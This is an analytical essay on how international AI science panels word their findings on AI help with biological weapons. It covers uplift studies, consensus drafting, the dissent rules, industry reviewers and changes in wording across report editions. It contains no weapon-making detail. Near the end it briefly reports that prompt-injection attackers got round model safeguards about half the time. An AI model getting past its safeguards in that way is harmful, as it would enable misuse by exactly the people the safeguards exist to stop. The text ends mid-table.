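# How international scientific panels word their findings on AI and biological weapons risk

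## The panels, the biological risk they assess, and why their wording matters

Several AI companies put extra safeguards on models they launched in 2025 after finding that they "could not exclude the possibility" of the models helping novices to develop biological or chemical weapons. The phrase comes from the executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) survey the scientific evidence on AI for governments. It is a non-exclusion statement, a claim that something "could not be ruled out". Such a statement means that safety has not been shown, but gives no probability of danger. A minister could therefore conclude that the models are dangerous and the state should restrict them, that the tests are poor and need more money, or that the companies have the matter in hand because they added safeguards.

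Two international bodies of scientists, both of which governments helped found, now publish assessments of this kind. They review other people's studies, rather than running their own experiments, and judge what the evidence shows overall. Ministers learn of that judgement only through the words used to express it.

### The two bodies

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The first roundtable discussed the misuse of advanced AI, including risks to biosecurity, according to the UK government's summary (2023). In a closing statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the summit agreed to support an international and independent report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua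 Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and he has chaired the work ever since.

More than 30 people write the report, and an Expert Advisory Panel comments on their drafts. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) nominated the panel's members. Bengio and colleagues' list of these countries includes China but not the United States. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the project's principles and defined its product as an up-to-date synthesis of the scientific literature. The principles drew on the practice of similar bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

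The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and belongs to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly established it without a vote on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they chose Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations says the panel is needed because governments already make consequential decisions about AI using evidence that changes rapidly and often conflicts.

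The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) therefore treats the malicious use of biology as outside its mandate wherever it touches the military domain, and refers to misuse by "non-State actors". It offers ministers no findings on other countries' weapons programmes.

The two bodies overlap. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and served as senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the UN panel cites several times. Any agreement between the two on biological risk is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had worked separately.

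Their main publications so far are these:

- **17 May 2024:** the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in time for a summit in Seoul.
- **29 January 2025:** the first full International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **October and November 2025:** two Key Updates, short reports that appear between full editions.
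- **3 February 2026:** the second full edition, with a press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), ahead of a summit in India.
- **1 July 2026:** the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

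The two series differ in scope. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI systems can do, and gave biological and chemical weapons their own section. The UN panel covers seven domains, from agriculture to human rights, and devotes only a few sentences to biological weapons.

### What the rule against recommendations forbids

Both bodies inform policy but do not recommend it. The UN General Assembly asked for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio and colleagues write that their report "does not make specific policy recommendations". They say they aim to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma, in which acting before the evidence is firm may entrench bad measures and waiting may leave society exposed. They do not say which of these risks a government should prefer to take.

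The rule excludes any sentence that tells a government what to do. The authors could not write, for example, that states should require makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders, or that states should ban the free release of certain biological AI models. Arguably they also could not call the current level of risk unacceptable, since that is a decision about how much danger a society will accept, which studies cannot settle.

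They may still estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, list the available measures, and judge how well each one works. Bengio and colleagues, for example, explain what screening DNA orders would prevent, and judge that better biosecurity can probably reduce biological risk at least in part. They also write that many AI tools for biology are free for anyone to download, which presents policymakers with "a difficult choice" between restricting the tools and supporting them for the sake of medicine, but they don't recommend either option.

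In practice, the line between findings and recommendations is blurred. In their section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues tell policymakers that they "must therefore strike a careful balance", which is an instruction, though too general to require any particular action. The UN panel goes further when it writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, which is hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

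The rule explains why the sentence about novices contains no advice to the minister on whether to restrict the models, but not why it contains no probability. A probability is a finding, and neither mandate forbids one. The 2026 edition contains numerical forecasts of AI capabilities, prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies expert prediction.

### The risk, and how researchers measure it

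A biological weapon uses a toxin or a living agent, such as a virus or bacterium, to do deliberate harm. Making one requires knowledge, practical skill, equipment and materials. The worry about general-purpose AI systems (those that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots) is that they could provide the knowledge and some of the skill. Most of the relevant information is already public, but it is scattered and hard for an outsider to interpret. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system can gather this information, explain it and apply it to a particular person's problem, which reduces the expertise that person needs. AI does not supply the equipment or materials, and some of the experts they cite hold that the need for equipment and regulated materials, along with the difficulty of the procedures, still hinders beginners.

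The reports often refer to novices, meaning people without specialist training in biology, because there are few trained specialists. If AI systems put a weapon within novices' reach, many more people could attempt to make one, even if each attempt remained unlikely to succeed. Researchers still disagree about whether AI helps novices more than it helps people who already have the expertise.

Measuring uplift would settle much of this. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a baseline such as the internet alone. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, one that may use only the internet and one that may also use an AI system. Both groups attempt the same task, and the uplift is the AI group's success rate minus the internet group's. Testing the model by itself does not measure uplift, because a model might answer virology exam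 questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

An invented example shows how such a study can lead to a non-exclusion statement. Suppose each group has 20 people, and two finish the task with the internet alone while three finish it with AI. The measured uplift is 5 percentage points. With groups this small, the usual 95 per cent interval, which gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −15 to +25 points. The AI system may have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled the success rate. A company with that result could not honestly claim either that its model helps novices or that it doesn't, but it could say that it was unable to exclude the possibility that the model helps them. With 2,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly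 3 to 7 points, and the company could report that the model helped.

### Why direct tests are scarce

Researchers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues mention synthesizing a pharmaceutical and culturing low-risk bacteria as examples. These experiments assume that help with the harmless task would carry over to the dangerous one. Proxy tasks also tend to cover a single stage of a long process, so a good result does not show that the same person could manage the rest.

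Researchers who run or publish a realistic study could also break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, even unintentionally. The results may also contain information hazards, which are facts that could do harm simply by becoming known. For example, a detailed account of where an AI system helped people most would also be useful to someone planning a biological attack. Some evaluators therefore publish their results in little detail, and others withhold them altogether.

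Governments hold relevant data too, especially on the use of AI by other states, and much of it is classified. The founding principles of the International AI Safety Report allow for this by making its process open "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". A minister may therefore have seen intelligence that the report does not draw on. AI companies also hold their own information, and the UN panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some of the best evidence on the risk may never be published, and a scientific panel that works from published literature has to describe the risk without it.

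### Three reasons for a cautious sentence

Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, and the UN panel drew on its 40 members. Texts like these come from consensus drafting, in which many authors or reviewers must be able to accept the text, whether or not they vote on it. They can accept it without fully agreeing. The UN panel describes its text as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

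The most common tool of consensus drafting is the hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim or limits who is committed to it. "May" weakens a claim, while "some experts argue" leaves it at full strength but attributes it to unnamed people, so the authors need not endorse it. "Substantial uncertainty remains" can apply to nearly any subject, and readers learn little from it unless the authors say what they are uncertain about and how uncertain they are.

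A panel may hedge a finding because the evidence is weak. The caution is then accurate, and the authors should be able to name the missing study. Once someone has done that study, the wording should become firmer in one direction or the other. A minister who reads such a hedge knows that she can get more certainty by funding research.

Disagreement among the authors can produce the same words. Half of them might be fairly sure the danger is considerable and the other half fairly sure it is slight, and the sentence both can sign will say that the matter is uncertain. That wording conceals the two positions from the minister, who would learn more from seeing them, with the arguments for each and some idea of how many people hold them. More research may not help her much if the two camps interpret the same data differently.

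The drafting process can also produce cautious wording by itself. Any reviewer can object to a strong sentence, but few will bother to object to a weak one, so the wording may weaken over several rounds of comment even when the evidence is fairly good and most of the authors agree about it. Signs of this would be a published sentence that is vaguer than the studies behind it, or authors who write more plainly under their own names. In that case, the remedy would be to change the drafting procedure.

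The conditions for all three are present in assessments of biological risk. There are few experiments, experts disagree about how much the remaining barriers matter, and many people comment on the drafts. Readers cannot tell from a single sentence, such as the one about novices, which of the three produced it, but comparing reports can help. Successive editions of the International AI Safety Report used much the same procedure while the evidence grew, so changes in their wording probably reflect the evidence more than the procedure. The UN panel followed a different procedure but worked from largely the same literature. The IPCC's treatment of sea-level rise in 2007, when government delegates agreed the summary line by line, offers a parallel from an older field.

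## Who decides the text of the International AI Safety Report, and how dissent is recorded

In the International AI Safety Report, the writers choose which comments to accept, and the Chair decides the final wording. No government can veto a sentence, whereas at the IPCC government delegates must approve the summary line by line. Reviewers of the AI report can still influence it, and a sentence on biological weapons may have become vaguer because one of them objected. How easily that could happen depends on who sees the drafts, what power they have, and what happens to objections the writers reject.

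### From first draft to published text

Bengio and colleagues describe how the 2026 edition is written. The writing team, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads, produces early drafts, which outside subject experts read. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to 24 Senior Advisers (established researchers such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton), and to representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writing team considers the comments, incorporates them "where appropriate", and decides for itself what is appropriate.

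The writers, led by the Chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the panel "provided technical feedback only". A panel member who finds the statement about novices too alarming, or not alarming enough, can therefore ask for different wording but cannot insist on it.

The Chair has more power than the other writers. The rules that the UK government published in February 2024 gave him final authority over the report's scope and content, "including wording in the final version", and over who joined the writing group. He also appointed the Senior Advisers. The rules do not explain how the writers should settle disagreements, but the Chair could presumably settle them.

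The panel has less formal power than its title suggests, but the writers have reasons to keep its members content. Governments choose the members, some of whom are officials. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists the nominees for the first full edition, who include university researchers, France's AI coordinator and an employee of the US Department of Commerce. Members also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, according to the UK government's July 2025 membership notice, *International AI Safety Report*. Members unhappy with the text are unlikely to promote it with much energy.

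The secretariat is supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal to which Bengio belongs. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat convenes the panel, collates its comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. It has no authority over the wording, but its staff handle the panel's comments before the writers receive them. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, its notice accompanying the first full edition, the UK government undertook to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for it. Bengio wrote in his foreword to that edition that the government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

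The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute all reviewed the 2026 edition, and each also had a staff member who helped to write it. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that the number of reviewing organisations somewhat overstates how many outside opinions the draft received.

### The rule on dissent

The 2024 rules treat disagreement in the wider field separately from disagreement on the panel. For the wider field, they require reports to "clearly state where expert consensus exists" and to acknowledge "where and why" experts disagree. The UK government's interim edition partly does this for biological attacks. It groups them with large-scale job losses and loss of control over AI as possible risks whose likelihood researchers debate, and explains that views often differ because people have different expectations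 about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks, and whether those steps will work. This explanation is useful to a minister, but the summary does not give the number of researchers who hold each view.

For disagreement on the panel, the UK government laid down a sequence:

1. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel's members to a consensus on the content.
2. If the members still disagree after their meetings, the Chair decides.
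3. The members receive a near-final version of the report.
4. Any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in the report, in a footnote or an appendix.

Only panel members have the right to record their dissent in a footnote. This right does not extend to the people who write the section on biological weapons, the outside experts who check it, the Senior Advisers, or the reviewers from companies and civil society. A biologist on the writing team who thinks a sentence badly understates the danger can argue with her colleagues and the Chair, or publish her view elsewhere.

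The right to dissent also comes late in the process. Suppose a panel member objects to a firm claim in the consolidated draft and is satisfied when the writers add "may". The member then has no dissent to record, and readers cannot tell whether the "may" reflects disagreement or weak evidence. A formal dissent is published only when the writers have not changed the text enough to satisfy a member, and that member cares enough to object in public. A report can therefore contain no dissents even though the panel disagreed a good deal.

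It is unclear whether the rule still applied in 2026. The procedures covered only the interim edition and the full edition that followed it, and were to be reviewed and updated before any further reports. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice that introduces the rules, still referred readers to the principles and procedures after a July 2025 update, and still explained that a report can note dissenting views. But Bengio and colleagues mention neither a search for consensus on the panel nor a right to record dissent when they describe how they produced the 2026 edition.

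### The dissents on record

The interim edition of May 2024 has an annex called "Differing views". It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's nominee to the panel.

In the first note, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked that future editions assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and cover regulation as well as technical remedies. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, and called their absence a "significant omission".

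Neither note mentions biology. The first concerns wording, but Seoighe thought the language was too gloomy, not too vague. He was writing about the report as a whole, so it is unclear whether he would have changed the passage on biological attacks.

Seoighe's objections had mixed results, as far as an outsider can judge. In the 2025 edition, the writers added a statement to the opening page that "most of the time, in most applications", AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. This may have been a response to him, or to somebody else who made the same point. The series eventually moved away from his position on human rights. The narrower 2026 edition leaves human rights, fairness and privacy to other assessments, including the UN panel's.

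Neither of the full editions has a section of differing views. The rule also allows footnotes, so the lack of a section does not prove that every panel member was satisfied. Seoighe's two notes are the only dissents in the three editions that appear under their own heading. No such section records a panel member's objection to how the report describes biological risk.

In both the interim edition and the 2025 edition, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, how risky it is and how to reduce the risk. They did not say which questions, so the disputes might have included biological weapons, or might have concerned little besides the pace of AI progress. The corresponding page of the 2026 edition omits this statement. Its contributors may have agreed more, or the writers may just have cut the sentence.

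The table compares the three editions on these points and on others that the rest of this section explains.

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | over 100 |
| Countries with a panel nominee | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| US nominee | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce | none |
| Companies listed as reviewers | none | 14 | 18 |
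| Section of differing views | two notes, one author | none | none |
| Contributors say they "continue to disagree" | yes | yes | not on the corresponding page |
| Relation to contributors' views | "does not represent" them | "does not represent" them | "does not necessarily represent" them |

### What the disclaimers leave unknown

All three editions carry a disclaimer. In the first two, it stated that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported the work. Read literally, this is strange, because the next lines made the Chair ultimately responsible for the report, and the rules let him decide its wording. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues changed the phrase to "does not necessarily represent". This is more plausible, since Bengio, as Chair, surely agrees with much of the report, but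 readers still cannot tell which parts he agrees with.

A good argument for such a disclaimer is that the writers are summarising published evidence, and they can accept a sentence as a fair summary while privately believing the danger to be greater or smaller. The disclaimer also makes it easier for officials to take part, since nobody can later cite the report as their government's position.

But it means that a minister who reads that tests "could not exclude the possibility" of a model helping novices cannot find out whether the authors think such help is likely. She also cannot ask any particular person to defend the sentence, because no contributor has to agree with it.

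Publicity for the report suggests more agreement than the disclaimer does. The UK government wrote that the panel had overseen work on the interim edition. A February 2026 press release from Bengio's office, carried by PR Newswire, described the report as "backed by" the panel and said how many governments and international bodies had chosen its members. The report itself states only that these nominees gave technical feedback, but someone who read just the press release could reasonably conclude that the governments endorsed the findings on biological weapons.

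Bengio publicly separates his role as Chair from his work as an AI researcher. He spoke in both roles in *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published by the AI news site Transformer when the 2026 edition came out. As a researcher, he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, and compared it with the management of nuclear risks. The report could not have included that opinion, because it makes no policy recommendations. The interview is not evidence, though, that he considers the biological risk more certain than the report indicates.

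The 2025 edition contains one passage that readers can attribute to a person, a Chair's note by Bengio. It discusses early test results for a new model, o3, which OpenAI shared after the writing period ended on 5 December 2024 but before publication. Bengio admitted that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought one of the results out of reach, and he warned that the report's risk assessments predated these gains. He also noted that earlier advances in scientific and programming ability had produced more evidence of risks such as biological attacks. The report's format can therefore include a signed judgement, so readers who doubt it know whom to question.

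Drafts and review comments could also show how a sentence came about. Under the 2024 rules, the process should be "open and publicly known", subject to confidentiality and security, but nobody is required to publish drafts, comments or replies to comments. The 2026 edition lists its reviewers, including about 70 informal ones, but does not reproduce their comments. Readers can compare the wording of successive editions, but they cannot see what changed between the consolidated draft and the published text, or at whose request, so they cannot tell whether reviewers softened a finding.

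### The missing American nominee

The United States took part in the series from the beginning. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim edition and the full edition of January 2025. The UK government's July 2025 list still included an American, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries on the panel in the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

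Three months later, the United States was missing from the list in the 2026 edition, the only country to have dropped out since January 2025. The edition's opening pages do not explain the absence, which is easy to miss because they refer to "over 30 countries and international organisations". That description is correct because it covers 29 countries plus the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

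When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Its reasons are not known. American officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may equally have been withdrawing from international undertakings in general, since the country also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a reporter's question about the decision.

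Bengio's word "sign" is puzzling, because the 2024 procedures include no signing step. A country can nominate someone, who can then comment and dissent. If the country can also decide at the end whether to stay on the list, then staying implies some approval, despite the disclaimer. A government that dislikes a passage could gain some influence over the wording by threatening to leave, even without a veto. There is no evidence that the United States did this, or that its departure was related to biological weapons.

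The writers did not need American approval to publish, and the studies they cite are no weaker without it. But several of the companies whose safety tests matter most for biological risk are American, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the US government has more power over them than any other government. Its officials can now disregard the report more easily. Its earlier feedback may also have shaped sentences that remain in the text, although the country's name is not on the list. If the American nominee had used the right to dissent, readers might have learned which passages were at issue.

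### AI companies as reviewers

In 2024 the writers "intentionally excluded" private-sector representatives from the review "to avoid conflicts of interest", as Bengio explained in a note to the UK government's interim edition. However, Japan's nominee to the panel worked for Sony Group. In the same note, Bengio invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition. He reasoned that they were mainly responsible for recent advances in AI and also contributed to the research on risk that the report cites.

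Companies then became regular reviewers. The 14 that Bengio lists for the 2025 edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 list has 18 companies, adding OpenAI and omitting Zhipu. Some of these companies comment on drafts that discuss their own products. For example, the 2026 edition says that developers released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices, and leading firms in the industry had the chance to comment on that description.

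The companies do have information the writers need. They ran many of the tests and may have published only part of the results, so they can point out where a draft misreports what a test measured or describes a safeguard that no longer exists. They also see new risks early. For that reason, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission on the design of the UN panel, recommended an industry advisory council to provide up-to-date information on risks and trends. The council would include large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI.

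However, a developer has a commercial interest in how the report describes its models. It might press for milder wording about the danger to try to avoid regulation, or for more generous wording about its safeguards. It might also welcome a more alarming account if the resulting rules would burden smaller competitors more. This conflict of interest is especially awkward for biological risk because there are few independent experiments. A company can design the test, choose how much of the result to release, and then comment on how the report words the finding.

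In its notice on the 2025 edition, the UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" and that the review had included "valuable input" from industry leaders. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means control. Companies did not control the text, because the writers could refuse any comment, but any input that improved the text also influenced it.

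A panel can manage the conflict of interest by limiting the number of experts with industry ties or by disclosing interests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that each working group of the UN panel include no more than three experts with ties to industry. The 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report set no such limit and rely instead on reports being transparent about "the interests of those contributing". The writers print contributors' employers, and they noted that one Senior Adviser, Pascale Fung, had contributed before she took a job at Meta. In the interim edition's references, they put an asterisk beside every work published by an AI company and beside preprints with at least half their authors at AI companies. Readers can therefore discount a company's study of its own model, but not its comments on the draft, because the published text doesn't mark the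 sentences that such comments changed.

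## How the report's wording on biological risk changed from May 2024 to November 2025

In May 2024, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems did not present a clear current biological threat. Eighteen months later, it said that three leading developers could not rule out that people would misuse their newest models to help create biological weapons. Both the evidence and the kind of claim changed in that time, so a minister who read only these two statements might overestimate how much the danger had grown.

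Claims about capability are about what a model can do by itself, such as write a laboratory plan that experts rate highly. Claims about uplift are about how much the model helps people. Claims about likelihood are about how probable an attack is, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get the materials, and how good the defences are. A model might write an excellent plan that nobody is able or willing to follow, so a minister can infer little about the chance of an attack from a high test score. None of the four texts published in this period includes a probability of a biological attack.

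### May 2024: little evidence either way

The UK government's interim edition covered biology under "dual use science", meaning research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Its central claim was that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". The executive summary instead said there was "no strong evidence" that current systems pose the risk, which describes the state of the research rather than the danger itself. Evidence can be weak even when the threat is real if researchers have hardly looked.

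The second version fits what the writers knew. They had found only a few studies that compared AI systems with the internet, and they called the results mixed. No study had tested whether AI helps malicious people with practical laboratory work. In a footnote, they added that researchers were unsure how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and whether statistical significance is a good way to measure a model's risk. A small study can easily miss a real difference, as in the invented example with 20 people in each group.

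The writers were more guarded about the future. They wrote that large-scale future threats had "scarcely been assessed" and were "hard to rule out". The series has therefore contained a non-exclusion statement from the start, although at first it applied only to future systems and was the writers' own judgement. They also reported that experts disagreed about how much AI could help with laboratory troubleshooting compared with an internet search, but did not say how many experts took each side.

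### January 2025: OpenAI moves from "low" to "medium"

In the first full edition, Bengio and the other writers renamed the section to "Biological and chemical attacks" and changed its emphasis. They wrote, without a "may" or a "could" to qualify the claim about uplift, that growing evidence showed AI "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development for both novices and experts".

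Their main new evidence about chatbots came from OpenAI's tests of o1, a model it released in September 2024. They reported these results:

- Raters judged o1's plans for producing biological threats better than plans by experts with a PhD 72 per cent of the time.
- Raters preferred o1's laboratory instructions to instructions by people with a PhD 80 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the older GPT-4.
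- o1 identified errors in laboratory plans with 73 per cent accuracy, up from 57 per cent.
- On one set of questions related to biological weapons, o1 scored 80 per cent and its predecessor GPT-4o scored 15 per cent.

All four results measure capability. OpenAI concluded from its tests that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and it raised its biological risk rating for the model from "low" to "medium". According to the report, OpenAI did not assess whether o1 was useful to novices.

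In the section on biological attacks, the writers repeated the two labels without defining them. A minister could easily take "medium" to mean a medium chance of an attack, but OpenAI based the change on a conclusion about helping experts with planning. "Medium" was also OpenAI's rating of its own product, and the writers didn't say whether they agreed with it.

The report also described the comparison with experts in three ways. The body of the section gave the figure of 72 per cent. The key points at the start of the section said that the instructions from new models "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD". The executive summary said that an unnamed AI system "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet". "Surpass" makes the result sound better than 72 per cent does, and "sometimes" makes it sound worse, although the evidence was the same each time.

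The claim that AI lowers barriers for novices had less support. Bengio and colleagues cited tests in which AI helped novices develop plans faster than they could with the internet alone. But nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with instructions from a chatbot, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a novice with a good plan might be unable to carry it out. In the same key points as the claim about lower barriers, they also called the new models' practical usefulness to novices uncertain. The phrase "some barriers" is accurate if it refers to the time needed to make a plan, but a minister may well take it to mean more than that.

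The word "novice" is also ambiguous. The writers said it typically meant someone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant discipline, so a biology graduate could count as one. Some of the studies they reviewed used it for members of the public, and others did not define it. Two studies of "novices" may therefore have tested people with very different chances of success.

The January edition also describes the older evidence more firmly. The May edition called the evidence on uplift mixed and the effect unclear. The January edition said that earlier models had provided no significant improvement over plans people made using only the internet. This makes o1 look like a bigger change from earlier models, although small studies could have missed an improvement.

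Some of the remaining evidence came from AI models that predict the structure of molecules or design new proteins. In May the writers discussed protein-design tools mainly as "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. In January they counted broadly capable scientific models, such as the structure-prediction model AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI, though they noted that specialists debate the boundary. Their May definition already allowed this, but part of the apparent growth in what general-purpose AI could do in biology may come from counting these models.

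The report also placed the risks it could not rule out nearer to the present. It said that rapid gains on tests made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". In May, it had used similar words about future threats in general.

### The Chair's late note

Bengio added a signed Chair's note on OpenAI's o3 model after the writing period had ended. He reported better scores in programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, but no results from tests related to biological weapons. He argued that earlier gains of this kind had produced more evidence of biological risk, so o3's gains might do the same.

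Bengio wrote that there was "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". He did not claim that the biological risk had risen. The section on biological attacks kept its findings, and a footnote under its key points directs readers to the note. They can learn there that the assessment was already somewhat out of date, but not by how much or in which direction.

The note shows that a finding can enter the report within weeks of the deadline if the Chair is willing to sign it. But Bengio mentioned no review of the note by the Expert Advisory Panel or outside specialists, and OpenAI had published nothing about how o3 performed in real use. He sensibly wrote in the first person, stated the limits of the evidence, and left the reviewed findings unchanged. Other contributors, including biology specialists with a view on whether o3 changed the risk, could not add notes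 of their own.

The Key Updates later made additions between editions routine. In his foreword to the first, Bengio explained that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. The panel gave technical feedback on both updates, but Bengio did not mention any such feedback on the note. Unlike the full edition, neither update lists companies or civil society organisations as reviewers.

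### October 2025: developers' safeguards become evidence

In the first Key Update, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", and called the evidence "limited and contested". This sounds weaker than the January claim that AI was already lowering barriers. Both can be true, because AI can lower a barrier without enabling anyone to obtain a weapon, but the Key Update did not explain how the two claims were related.

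In their key points, a few pages earlier, the writers made the stronger claim that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". This describes something already happening, whereas the biological passage describes something that could happen soon. In that passage, they also noted a significant debate about whether current systems would give realistic attackers substantial help. If experts were still debating that, the key points went too far. The word "uplifting" also suggests a measured effect on people, but the writers gave no result from an experiment comparing people with and without AI.

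The report added a new test result, in which language models could troubleshoot virology laboratory protocols better than 94 per cent of the experts tested, using knowledge that virologists consider rare. This is again a result about capability. It makes uplift more plausible, since beginners need help with troubleshooting, but it doesn't show how far a beginner would get.

Biology appears in the update's opening highlights only through the precautions that developers had taken. The writers described three cases:

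- **Anthropic** released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include tighter security and limits on weapons-related use. It had not determined that the model had crossed the thresholds that require them, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could not rule out that further testing would show this.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with "High capability" safeguards. It lacked definitive evidence that they could help novices to create biological weapons, but had been unable to rule it out.
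- **Google DeepMind** released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional protections after determining that the model's technical knowledge of the same four kinds of weapon was an early warning sign.

With these cases, company decisions became the most prominent new evidence on biological risk. They have some value as evidence because a developer knows its model better than outsiders do. Extra safeguards also cost money and can annoy customers, so a company that adds them probably takes the risk seriously. But companies can take precautions without waiting for proof. They might also add safeguards to protect their reputation or prepare for regulation, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference.

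In the second Key Update, Bengio and his colleagues also wrote that developers' safety frameworks often do not connect a model's capabilities to their possible real-world effects. Companies' risk thresholds are often implicit in the measures they choose rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. A minister who learns that a developer has applied stronger safeguards therefore learns something about its policy but little about how likely an attack is.

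In the first update, Bengio and his colleagues cited company documents on new models from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that AI could help with biological work, and cited the same documents for the safeguards. A reader who treats the capabilities and the safeguards as separate reasons for concern is therefore partly counting the same company tests twice.

The writers were willing to print a probability, as they did for cyberattacks in the same update. It reported a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective by 2027, and defined the phrase as 95 to 100 per cent confidence. It reported no such forecast for biology, but repeated the developers' statement that they were unable to rule something out. Some of the vagueness in October therefore came from the sources, before any reviewer saw the draft.

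### November 2025: three findings become one

The second Key Update covers safeguards and risk management, and it discusses biology mainly in one passage of the introduction. There Bengio and his colleagues wrote that three developers' tests "could not rule out" that people might use the new models in making biological weapons. A footnote names the developers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For this claim they cited the first Key Update, which had described the three cases separately.

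The November sentence fits OpenAI's case best, although it leaves out the novices. Anthropic had been unsure whether its model crossed thresholds for four kinds of weapon, and the sentence mentions only one of them. According to the October update, Google DeepMind had found that its model knew enough to count as an early warning. The merged sentence is weaker than that finding, though not exactly false, because a company that sees a warning sign presumably cannot rule out misuse either. The difference matters to a minister because a warning sign is a reason to look more closely at that model, whereas a failure to rule something out may only mean that the tests were poor.

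The writers cited no new test result for this change. They needed a short introduction to a document on another subject, so the simplest explanation is that they condensed the earlier wording. The February 2026 edition has a similar merged statement.

Other findings in the November update make the safeguards look less reassuring. Bengio and his colleagues reported that attackers who had ten attempts could still get around models' defences about half the time. That figure comes from tests of prompt injection, in which people write inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and the tests were not specific to biology. Bengio and his colleagues also reported that models anyone can download were less than a year behind the best restricted ones, and that methods for preventing misuse of the downloadable models were immature. If so, a capability that three companies were guarding in 2025 could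 soon be available without those safeguards.

### New evidence and new phrasing

The table gives the central claim in each text. The last column shows what the writers said could not be ruled out, and who made that judgement.

| | Central claim | Kind of claim | Main evidence | Not ruled out, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI systems "do not present a clear current threat" | Likelihood of harm | A few studies comparing AI with the internet | Future large-scale threats (the writers) |
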